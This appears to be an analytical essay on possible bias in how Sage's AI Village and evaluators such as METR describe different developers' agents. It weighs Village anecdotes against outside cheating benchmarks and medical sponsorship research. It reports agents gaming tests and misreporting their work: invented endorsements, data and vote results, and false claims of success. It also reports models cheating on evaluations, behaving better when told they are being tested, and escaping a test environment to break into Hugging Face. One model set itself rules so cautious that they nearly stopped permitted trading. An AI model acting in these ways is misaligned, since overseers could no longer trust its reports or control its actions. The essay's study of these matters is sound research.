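Even a model that joins promptly can be at a disadvantage if the scaffold doesn't suit it. Sage gives Gemini agents extra instructions to use a tool that finds a button's coordinates before every click, and never to make more than one tool call in a reply. These corrections are reasonable, but Sage adds them after noticing that a model is struggling, so a model gets this help only if someone at Sage is watching it closely enough. By December 2026, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had one of these rules in their memories. Sage may have extended the instructions to other models, or these agents may have worked out the rules themselves.

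#### Text-only tools

DeepSeek-V3.2 is text-only, so Sage wrote a script that lets it use Gmail, but the model sometimes has to ask other agents to do things on websites. By the fall of 2026 it was posting 20.8 chat messages an hour, more than any other agent, perhaps partly because it needs this help.

DeepSeek-V3.2's earlier record suggests that the tools were not the main cause. From November 2025 to March 2026, the period covered by Gemini 3 Pro's profile, it posted only 8.3 messages an hour, fewer than most of the other agents. In July 2026 Sage gave it the new goal of building as many good relationships as possible with agents outside the Village. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same goal, yet posted only 0.7 messages an hour that fall. Neither the tools nor the goal alone can account for the difference, so some of it probably comes from the models or the habits stored in their memories.

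From July to early November 2026, Sage gave many of the agents individual goals. GPT-5.6 Sol had to make as much play money as possible on a prediction market, while Claude Fable 5 sold merchandise and Claude Opus 4.8 helped the other agents reach their goals. These assignments show what agents do in a wide range of jobs, but they make developers much harder to compare, since a model may look timid or generous partly because of its job. The pairs of agents that shared a goal are better for comparing developers. For example, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had to attract readers to a news site about the Village.

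#### One model in two scaffolds

Sage's trial with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 found no major difference in competence, but the copies behaved differently. The second copy joined on January 26, 2026, and mostly typed commands instead of clicking. According to AI Digest's AI-written profile, *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, during a contest to publish breaking news this copy wrote programs to collect old US government notices and posted more than 400,000 of them as stories. The profile attributes the copy's preference for automation and bulk work to the scaffold.

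The two copies sent messages at about the same rate, 17.0 and 16.8 an hour. But they had separate memories as well as different scaffolds, and one pair is too few to separate the scaffold's effect from chance. Still, if a different scaffold can change what one model spends its time on, a common scaffold could bring out different habits in models from different developers. Sage would need to run a GPT and a Gemini model in their developers' own coding tools to find out whether the usual scaffold suits Claude best.

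Outsiders can check only part of this because the scaffold's code is not public and Sage leaves the exact prompts out of the transcripts it shares, though it may release them separately to vetted researchers. Sage keeps a dated log of changes to the prompts, tools, memory and roster, according to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*. Researchers can use it to see whether a model's behavior changed when Sage changed the software around it.

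### What no outside group can test

Nonprofits can't test models that developers keep to themselves or release only to selected partners. The public version of a model can also differ from the one its developer studies internally. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards in an evaluation based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. When given hard or impossible tasks, the model went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases.

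In the Village, the same model set itself such cautious rules for the prediction market that they nearly stopped it from trading, until a staff member and a viewer pointed this out. The two results are compatible, since the tasks were very different and Sage could use only the public version. But Sage could not have learned from months of observing that version how often the model would overstep in OpenAI's test.

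Open-weight models are easier to study in full. Anyone with enough computing power can run DeepSeek-V3.2 without a developer's filters and try to remove the restraints it learned in training. Outsiders can therefore test a Chinese open-weight model for its worst behavior more thoroughly than they can test Claude or GPT, and may find more of it for that reason alone.

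## How the agents' behavior is described

METR has acknowledged that its need to stay on good terms with AI companies affected how it wrote about them. Sage has published nothing similar about its relationships, and it compares developers' models openly and sometimes rudely. In a few places it has described Claude models more kindly than other models, but it has also published some of the most damaging evidence against them. Outside tests support parts of Sage's ranking of developers and contradict others. No public evidence connects its wording to a funder or developer.

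### METR's account of its compromises

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR explained in a footnote to the summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way.

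A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its nonpublic information. Companies could also redact or anonymize that information. METR set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and it disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor changes based on their comments, but the companies could not veto the public report.

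METR also wrote that it sometimes "refrained from making an unflattering claim" because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies' capabilities or safety.

Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normally good practice, but it becomes a bias if the writer keeps equally weak claims that favor the company. METR didn't say whether it had applied the same standard to both kinds of claim. It mentioned the omissions while explaining how its relationships had affected its work, which suggests it might have been blunter about a company it didn't depend on. A comment below the summary said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

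Avoiding comparisons makes it harder to favor one company over another, but it doesn't prevent leniency towards all of them. The right to withdraw silently could mislead readers more. If a company withdrew because its results were alarming, the remaining results would make the industry look safer, and readers wouldn't know that a company had left. There is no sign that this happened, but the rule would have hidden such a withdrawal.

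METR says that, apart from exceptions it marked in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than in its earlier evaluations, and it thinks future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards. This defense is reasonable, since the companies might not have taken part on stricter terms, and outsiders know about the compromises only because METR described them. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment about which redactions mattered.

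### Review rights before and after

Developers have had more control over some of METR's other reports. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including one that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities. METR listed these assurances and said it had not independently verified them.

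When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, soon after the exercise with the four companies, OpenAI again had to approve the text. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

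According to the report that OpenAI approved, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The cheating also made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR normally estimates a "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An evaluator could have made the model look weak or strong by publishing only one figure, but METR published all three and said none was reliable.

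METR interpreted some of the bad behavior in OpenAI's favor. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had noticed and told METR. METR found that reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, but it also lets a sympathetic evaluator find something encouraging in a bad result. To show that it wasn't being lenient, METR would have to reason the same way about a developer that gave it nothing.

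There are few cases to compare. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve involved partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR was therefore freest in what it could write about companies that had given it no help, though that doesn't show it treated them more harshly.

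### Sage's judgments by developer

Sage makes the comparisons that METR avoided. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. After OpenAI reported on the incident in August, Sage compared it with what had happened in the Village and summed up the models by developer:

- **Anthropic:** Sage had not caught Claude models cheating. In a chess tournament that the agents organized themselves, only the Claude agents refused to let a chess program play for them.
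- **OpenAI:** GPT models had "blatantly cheated from the start". Sage's examples were o3 on a personality test and GPT-5.5 at Wordle.
- **Google:** Gemini models would "casually make up data".
- **DeepSeek:** DeepSeek-V3.2 was "the most misaligned model in the Village", because it had the highest detected rate of duping other agents. A misaligned model pursues aims that the people responsible for it did not intend.

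Sage also reported some things in OpenAI's favor. It found GPT-5.6 Sol the least bossy agent in the Village, and noted that the GPT-5.6 agents had given themselves stricter limits on contacting people than Sage had given them. It acknowledged that it had picked, in hindsight, observations that matched OpenAI's incident.

This ranking is favorable to Anthropic, and the couple behind Sage's largest funder used to own Anthropic shares. But the Claude models may have ranked well because they behaved better.

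### A test on the same behavior

In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky of Sage discusses false statements by several developers' agents, so readers can compare the wording used for each. Tekofsky reviewed the agents' emails, memories and written reasoning in November 2025, after Sage had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. Tekofsky found no case in which an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so, and therefore avoided calling the falsehoods lies.

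The article's most detailed example is about the Claude agents, which had written to charities about their tool for finding poverty benefits. Heifer International turned the tool down in separate replies to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had nevertheless "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Opus 4.1's memory still contained a note of the rejection it had received.

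The agents then promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers used the game every day, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and player numbers. These false claims did not start with a misunderstood reply, as the earlier ones had.

Tekofsky asked whether the Claude agents were worse than the rest and answered "Maybe". GPT-5 sent only seven emails, which contained some of the same false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky named it the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far".

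Someone trying to promote Claude would be unlikely to have written this. But the award to Gemini was based on very little evidence. Even if 35% of Gemini's emails usually contained a falsehood, it would have had a 5% chance of sending seven without one, assuming each email was independent. In the puzzle-game campaign, most of the Claude agents also stayed accurate for the first five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped before it made an error.

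The treatment of o3 was less even-handed. o3 had sent no such emails, so Tekofsky could not tell how truthful they would have been, but added that "our guess is not very". The guess had some basis. When viewers asked about a vote on whether o3 should remain leader, it announced a favorable result without checking, although nine of the 13 votes were against it. It also tended to invent placeholder data, such as a name or password, and later treat it as real. Still, Tekofsky was only predicting that o3 would be dishonest, while Claude agents had already been caught making things up dozens of times in the same situation.

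The table shows how Sage worded similar behavior by different developers' models, in this article and in its August 2026 comparison.

| Behavior | Agents | Sage's description |
|---|---|---|
| Invented endorsements and user numbers | Claude models, 2025 | "Doublethink"; convenient "facts" |
| Reported success on tasks they had not done | Claude models, 2025 | Overreporting when they "should know better" |
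| Made up a vote result | o3, 2025 | "Baby's-first-power-seeking" |
| Made up data | Gemini models, 2026 | An example of reward hacking |
| Cheated at Wordle | GPT-5.5, 2026 | "Blatantly cheated" |

Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In August Sage used Gemini's invented data as an example, then said it had not caught Claude models cheating. Yet by Tekofsky's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had invented data too. The agents also tested themselves on their own benchmark, and because they did the grading, a false report of success was very close to a false score. During that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot.

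This is the clearest sign that Sage's reports favor Claude. Sage could reply that "cheating" means breaking the rules of a task, and that the Claude agents had not done this when they exaggerated in emails. It may also have been thinking of newer models. The August comparison includes neither explanation, and a reader who saw only that text would think Claude's record was better than it was.

Sage's staff may have formed an impression of each developer's models over more than a year and then chosen wording and examples that fit it. That would be description bias, but neither a funder nor a developer would have caused it.

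### What the Village's own counts show

Sage has sometimes described the agents' behavior using word counts rather than impressions. *The AI Village in Numbers*, a September 2025 post on the AI Village blog, analyzed the chat messages of 12 agents that had each run for 2 to 286 hours. Sage used standard word lists to measure positive, negative and emotional language, and also measured vocabulary, sentence length, contractions, emojis and slang.

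It concluded that Anthropic's models were best at getting things done, while OpenAI's models led on several measures of style. GPT-4o was the most cheerful, o3 had the richest vocabulary and GPT-5 was the most formal. The subtitle credited OpenAI with the "most polite, most cheerful, and most eloquent model".

Sage warned that the pattern might be chance. Half of the agents were OpenAI's, so if every agent was equally likely to win each measure, OpenAI had a 12.5% chance of winning all of three measures chosen in advance. A coincidence was more likely than that, because Sage looked at about nine measures of style and could pick out the interesting ones afterwards. With nine independent measures, the chance of OpenAI winning at least three would be about 91%.

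The claim about Anthropic has a similar weakness. Two of the four agents that had run for more than 200 hours were Claude models, and the other eight agents had run for 50 hours or less. Claude's record included large parts of a fundraiser and a live event, which agents only a few weeks old had little chance to match.

In a count of negative words over the whole period, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored barely higher than o3 and lower than Claude Opus 4.1, despite its reputation for distress. It had gained that reputation after a bad time selling merchandise, and its use of negative words peaked in the middle of July 2025. None of the agents used much negative language, with every score below 6%. Counting words from a list doesn't distinguish complaints from quotations or jokes, but it applies the same rule to every developer's agents.

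### Comparison with outside tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating under more controlled conditions in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models hacking tasks in simulated computer systems and set limits on what they could attack. It counted any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating. Another AI model searched the records for violations, and staff checked its performance against cases they had found by hand. The search could miss some cheating, so AISI treated the rates it measured as minimums.

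All five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for the three OpenAI models and lower rates for the two Anthropic models. All of them except Claude Mythos Preview, which Sage couldn't get, were also in the Village.

AISI's results support Sage's view that the GPT models of mid-2026 cheated more than Claude models, though the difference was much smaller than Sage's wording implied. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the closest rates, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance if AISI ran each model about 475 times, as it did GPT-5.4.

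The results also suggest why Sage might not have caught Claude cheating. If Opus 4.7 cheated in the Village at the 9.1% rate that AISI detected, staff would have to watch it closely through about 32 opportunities to cheat to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Sage hasn't said how many opportunities it checked. Reading the agents' reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. The models also didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked.

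Gray Swan, a security startup, got a different ranking in December 2026 with newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and measured how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives figures for the Claude models.

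| Developer | AISI, July 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 14.1%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%; GPT-5.5: 11.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%; Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Google | Not tested | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | Not tested | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

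The tasks in the two columns were different, so comparing them can't show that OpenAI's models improved. Gray Swan's ranking shows that a general statement about "GPTs" can become outdated within months, but it doesn't prove that Sage was wrong in August, before GPT-6.2 came out. Google's poor results fit Sage's low opinion of Gemini, but the rates for its models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name alone doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave.

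As a company, Gray Swan may have commercial reasons to please some developers. It writes its own tests and keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them but also makes them harder for outsiders to check. Its ranking is a useful second opinion to compare with Sage's, but it shouldn't be treated as the correct answer.

Another test shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reported early results from a benchmark that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan had given them the same score. In one scenario, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1. These results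 are tentative, and only one scenario tested the added line, but they suggest a model can look more honest in a test than elsewhere.

The Village may avoid some of this problem because its tasks usually look less like tests. But its agents know that people are watching, and Sage thinks they probably also know that nobody trains or selects them on their performance. A low cheating rate in a benchmark or a clean record in the Village is not enough to establish how a model would behave in ordinary use.

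### One copy, and a few chosen stories

Only one copy of each model was running, so Sage's judgments of models are judgments of individual agents. This matters most for DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sage called the most misaligned and which was the most talkative agent that fall. If Sage measured how many times per hour an agent duped others, an agent that wrote many messages would look worse than an equally deceptive but quieter one. A rate per message would avoid this.

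In the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky described giving all the models fresh memories in a side village and then giving each the same request. O3 was the quickest to use placeholder data. This is stronger evidence about o3 than the story of the leadership vote, because a model with fresh memories can't be continuing an old habit. A count of how often each model used placeholder data would make the evidence stronger.

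Staff also decide which stories most readers see. Between late August 2025 and early July 2026, the AI Village blog carried 12 posts. Two had titles about Gemini's troubles, *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* and *Saving Gemini*. The only title about Claude was *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, and the title of the article about Claude's false emails named no developer. Someone who read only the titles would think worse of Google's models than of Anthropic's. But Kozobarich wrote the first Gemini article as a guest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did have unusual difficulties.

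#### Summaries written by Claude

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries of the 2025 goals on AI Digest's timeline, and each summary carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. Claude was therefore describing a competition among different developers' models that included itself and other Claude models.

At least two of the summaries contain errors or omissions that favor Claude. According to the summary of the August 2025 games contest, Claude Opus 4.1 had probably won, partly by finishing a game of Mahjongg Solitaire. Tekofsky later wrote that Opus 4.1 had claimed to be winning at Mahjong but "never even managed to match a single piece". In the post with the word counts, the winner is a different model, Claude Opus 4. The summarizer probably relied on Opus 4.1's claims about itself.

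The summary of the poverty goal said that the agents had emailed more than 50 charities and received no replies. In fact Heifer had replied twice, and the summary also left out that the Claude agents had then misrepresented those replies. The summary of the puzzle game goal, written before the goal had ended, described more than 120 marketing emails and "some early engagement signals", but it too omitted the claims the agents had invented.

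These errors don't prove that Claude favored its own developer. A summarizer that works from the agents' messages will tend to repeat their claims, and another company's model might have made the same mistakes. The Claude summaries could also be unflattering to Claude. One attributed Claude Opus 4's win in the merchandise contest to "prolific Telegraph article spam" (Telegraph is a publishing site). But a summarizer that repeats agents' exaggerated accounts of their success will favor whichever agents exaggerate most, and Claude models exaggerated a great deal in 2025.

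### Anecdotes and human-like language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, critiques research into whether AI models "scheme", that is, secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Several of its authors worked at AISI. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test. They thought research on scheming risked the same mistakes.

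In a well-known anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or making one sign for the water and another for the bird. A single episode isn't enough to tell which she was doing.

Many of the Village's stories have the same weakness, because the behavior they describe has more than one possible explanation. When o3 announced a false vote result, it might have been trying to stay in charge, or it might have filled in a missing number, as it often did elsewhere. Calling this "power-seeking" favors the first explanation. The Claude agents' false claims also helped them towards their goal, but Tekofsky thought the most obvious explanation was "doublethink", which suggests confusion more than ambition.

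Sage's character sketches have a similar effect. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (September 2025) describes the Claude models as having an "inexorable earnestness" because they keep working on the task, and says Claude 3.7 Sonnet is so nice that it would surely offer visitors lemon cookies. "Earnest" implies a good motive, but an agent stuck in a loop could be just as persistent. The jokes make the reports pleasant to read, and few people will take the cookies literally, but readers may still end up liking Claude more than its actions justify.

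Tekofsky has answered part of this criticism, though apparently without Summerfield's paper in mind. In the Thing of Things interview, Tekofsky said that calling o3 manipulative described how it looked to an outside observer, not what it experienced or was really doing. Such words can also be useful if they predict what an agent will do next. Sage's staff expected o3 to keep putting itself in charge, and it did so repeatedly. But seeing o3 as manipulative can affect how staff interpret its next ambiguous action, even if they don't think it has inner motives.

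Anecdotes are also useful, because some important behavior may be too rare or strange for anyone to have designed a test for it. Sage's email stories are good evidence that agents have made false claims, since the claims can be checked against Heifer's actual replies, but they can't be used to compare developers.

AISI's study of cheating avoided several of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues described. AISI defined cheating by what a model did, without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, and applied the definition to every run instead of selecting memorable ones. It could therefore report that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs without deciding whether the model was earnest, confused or manipulative.

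## What is known about sponsors' effects on findings, and how to test for them here

In medicine, studies sponsored by a product's maker are about a third more likely to reach a conclusion that favors the product. There seems to be no comparable figure for charities that fund AI research, and the medical figure is a poor guide to them. But Sage has released the Village's logs, so outsiders could test directly whether Sage's staff judge some developers' models more leniently. They could have people grade the same incidents with and without the models' names.

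### Drug trials and tobacco reviews

Researchers usually measure a sponsor's effect by collecting many trials of similar treatments, grouping them by who paid, and comparing their results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combines 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

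The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 company-sponsored studies did.

| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favored the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
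| Results on harms favored the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on conclusions. They had too little data on harms to say much.

The company-sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as how they randomly assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of patients. They were better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). A reader who checked only these measures would have missed the difference. A company can run a careful trial and still make its drug look better than it is, for example by comparing it with a weak alternative.

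The reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favorable results. That conclusion may be a little too strong, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to Sage because it concerns how researchers describe results they already have. For example, in animal research, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies without industry money reported larger benefits from statins, which lower cholesterol. Yet the conclusions favored statins in 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies and only 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, that difference could just about be due to chance.

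The pattern also appears in more recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with at least some industry money. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding.

The effect can be much larger when authors interpret other people's evidence. Lisa Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, and Deborah Barnes studied 106 review articles in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, topic and year.

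### How the Village's funders differ from drug companies

The risk ratios above can't predict how much Sage's funders affect its reports, or even in which direction, because Coefficient Giving's interests differ from a drug company's. A drug company sells the product under test, often designs the trial, and may employ some of the authors. Coefficient Giving sells no AI models, and the couple behind it have given up any personal profit from their Anthropic shares. It also has financial ties to one developer but fears what all of them are building, so it is hard to say what result would be favorable to it.

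A developer that gave Sage credits would be more like a drug company, because it would be supporting a study of its own product. But the Village compares rival products from several companies, only some of which might be sponsors.

The medical method is also hard to apply here, because it requires many similar studies with different sponsors. There is only one Village, and Sage has had the same main funder throughout. Researchers can, however, compare how Sage treats different developers' models within the Village.

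### Company ties in AI and social media research

There is much less evidence of this kind about AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. In that period, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

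This shows that company-funded work gets more attention, but not that its findings favor the companies. Companies may fund better researchers or give them more computing power. The count also relies on acknowledgments, so it misses funding that authors didn't mention.

The closest field with evidence on which questions researchers ask is social media research, where academics also depend on companies for access to what they study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in leading journals for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, counting funding, employment and recent collaboration with company employees. They found ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% revealed one to readers. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

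Articles with company ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and rarer in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would fit companies steering attention from their products to their users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this. Researchers who study individual users may need more help from companies. The definition of a tie was also broad, since one recent paper with a company employee was enough.

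In a comparison of public funding records with journal editors' own CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Public records could also miss developer credits at Sage.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a popular public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a question, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that this is meant to keep a model's reputation from affecting the result.

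Chatbot Arena's ranking was unfair even though voters didn't see the models' names before voting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that the organizers let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose luck typically moves a version's score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of 27 identical versions would then score about 20 points above their true level on average, while a developer that tested only one version would on average gain nothing. In practice the versions differ, so some of the gain is real, and more votes reduce the part that comes from luck.

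Some developers also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The shares differed partly because the site showed some companies' models more often and removed open models more readily. The organizers had retired 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. In an experiment, training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

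Several authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena and would benefit from the changes they propose, such as publishing every score and limiting private tests. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that the site was showing their model less often than others. They suggest that the advantages may have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large developers. If so, the ranking could have become biased without anyone intending it.

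The Village isn't open to the same manipulation, because Sage adds the public version of a model, anyone can watch, and no developer is known to have a right to withdraw a bad result. The Arena also shows that blinding has limits. Voters who don't know the models' names can judge two answers fairly, but they can't control which models the organizers show them.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics. OpenAI then commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

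The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI as the sponsor without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but didn't receive it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. In the meantime, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Ars Technica reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. When Epoch AI disclosed the partnership, it didn't explain that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions.

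In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said Epoch AI should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell them. He said the contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later said that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements could be true if Epoch AI was allowed to mention an AI company but not to name OpenAI.

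Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had not seen a separate "hold-out set", which Epoch AI could use to check models independently. But bruce pointed out in *bruce's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, citing Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, that the set didn't exist yet. Epoch AI confirmed that it was still finalizing the set's 50 problems and said that OpenAI would receive them without the solutions. OpenAI could therefore still have tried to solve them itself, which made the set less secure than Besiroglu had implied.

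#### What the dispute showed about the scores

OpenAI announced that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to the problems in training, but OpenAI had not replied by the time the article appeared. Access could also have helped without training, for example if OpenAI had chosen the version of o3 that scored best on the problems.

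Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove that the first score was dishonest, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and the two tests may have used different amounts of computing power and different problem sets. There is also no evidence that Epoch AI changed a problem or a score to please OpenAI.

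Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. According to Epoch AI, Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, so a charitable funder also paid for work on a benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned.

Sage has no known contract that bars it from naming a sponsor. If it signed one, outsiders checking for bias wouldn't know which developer Sage might favor.

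### A blind test of Sage's judgments

Researchers can use the Village dataset to look for description bias without knowing Sage's contracts. It contains about 1.14 million computer-use turns, each recording an action and the model's messages, often with a screenshot. It also has about 123,000 chat messages, the agents' memories, and a dated log of changes to the scaffold. The dataset's current description lists 31 agents, and Sage updates the data about once a week.

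A study could work as follows:

1. Choose incidents by a fixed rule, such as a random sample of cases in which an agent reported success but its screenshots show that it failed.
2. Remove the names of models and developers, including from email addresses and other agents' messages.
3. Ask raters to grade how serious each incident is from 0 to 10, using written definitions, and to guess which developer made the model.
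4. Some weeks later, show the raters the same incidents in a different order, this time with the names, and ask them to grade each one again.
5. For each developer, subtract the average blind grade from the average grade with names, then compare these shifts.

The incidents should come from the logs, because Sage's blog includes only those it chose to write about. The dataset's AI-written summaries are also a poor starting point, because the model that wrote them couldn't see inside the computer sessions and AI Digest warns that agents often misreport what happened.

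#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that Sage's staff grade 80 incidents from each of three developers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Developer | Average with names hidden | Average with names shown | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.2 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 | 6.0 | +0.4 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.1 | +0.2 |

Raters graded the OpenAI incidents 0.4 points higher even when they didn't know whose incidents they were. Those incidents may have been worse, so this difference isn't evidence of bias. When raters saw the names, the difference grew to 1.2 points, which puts the estimated effect of the names at 0.8 points.

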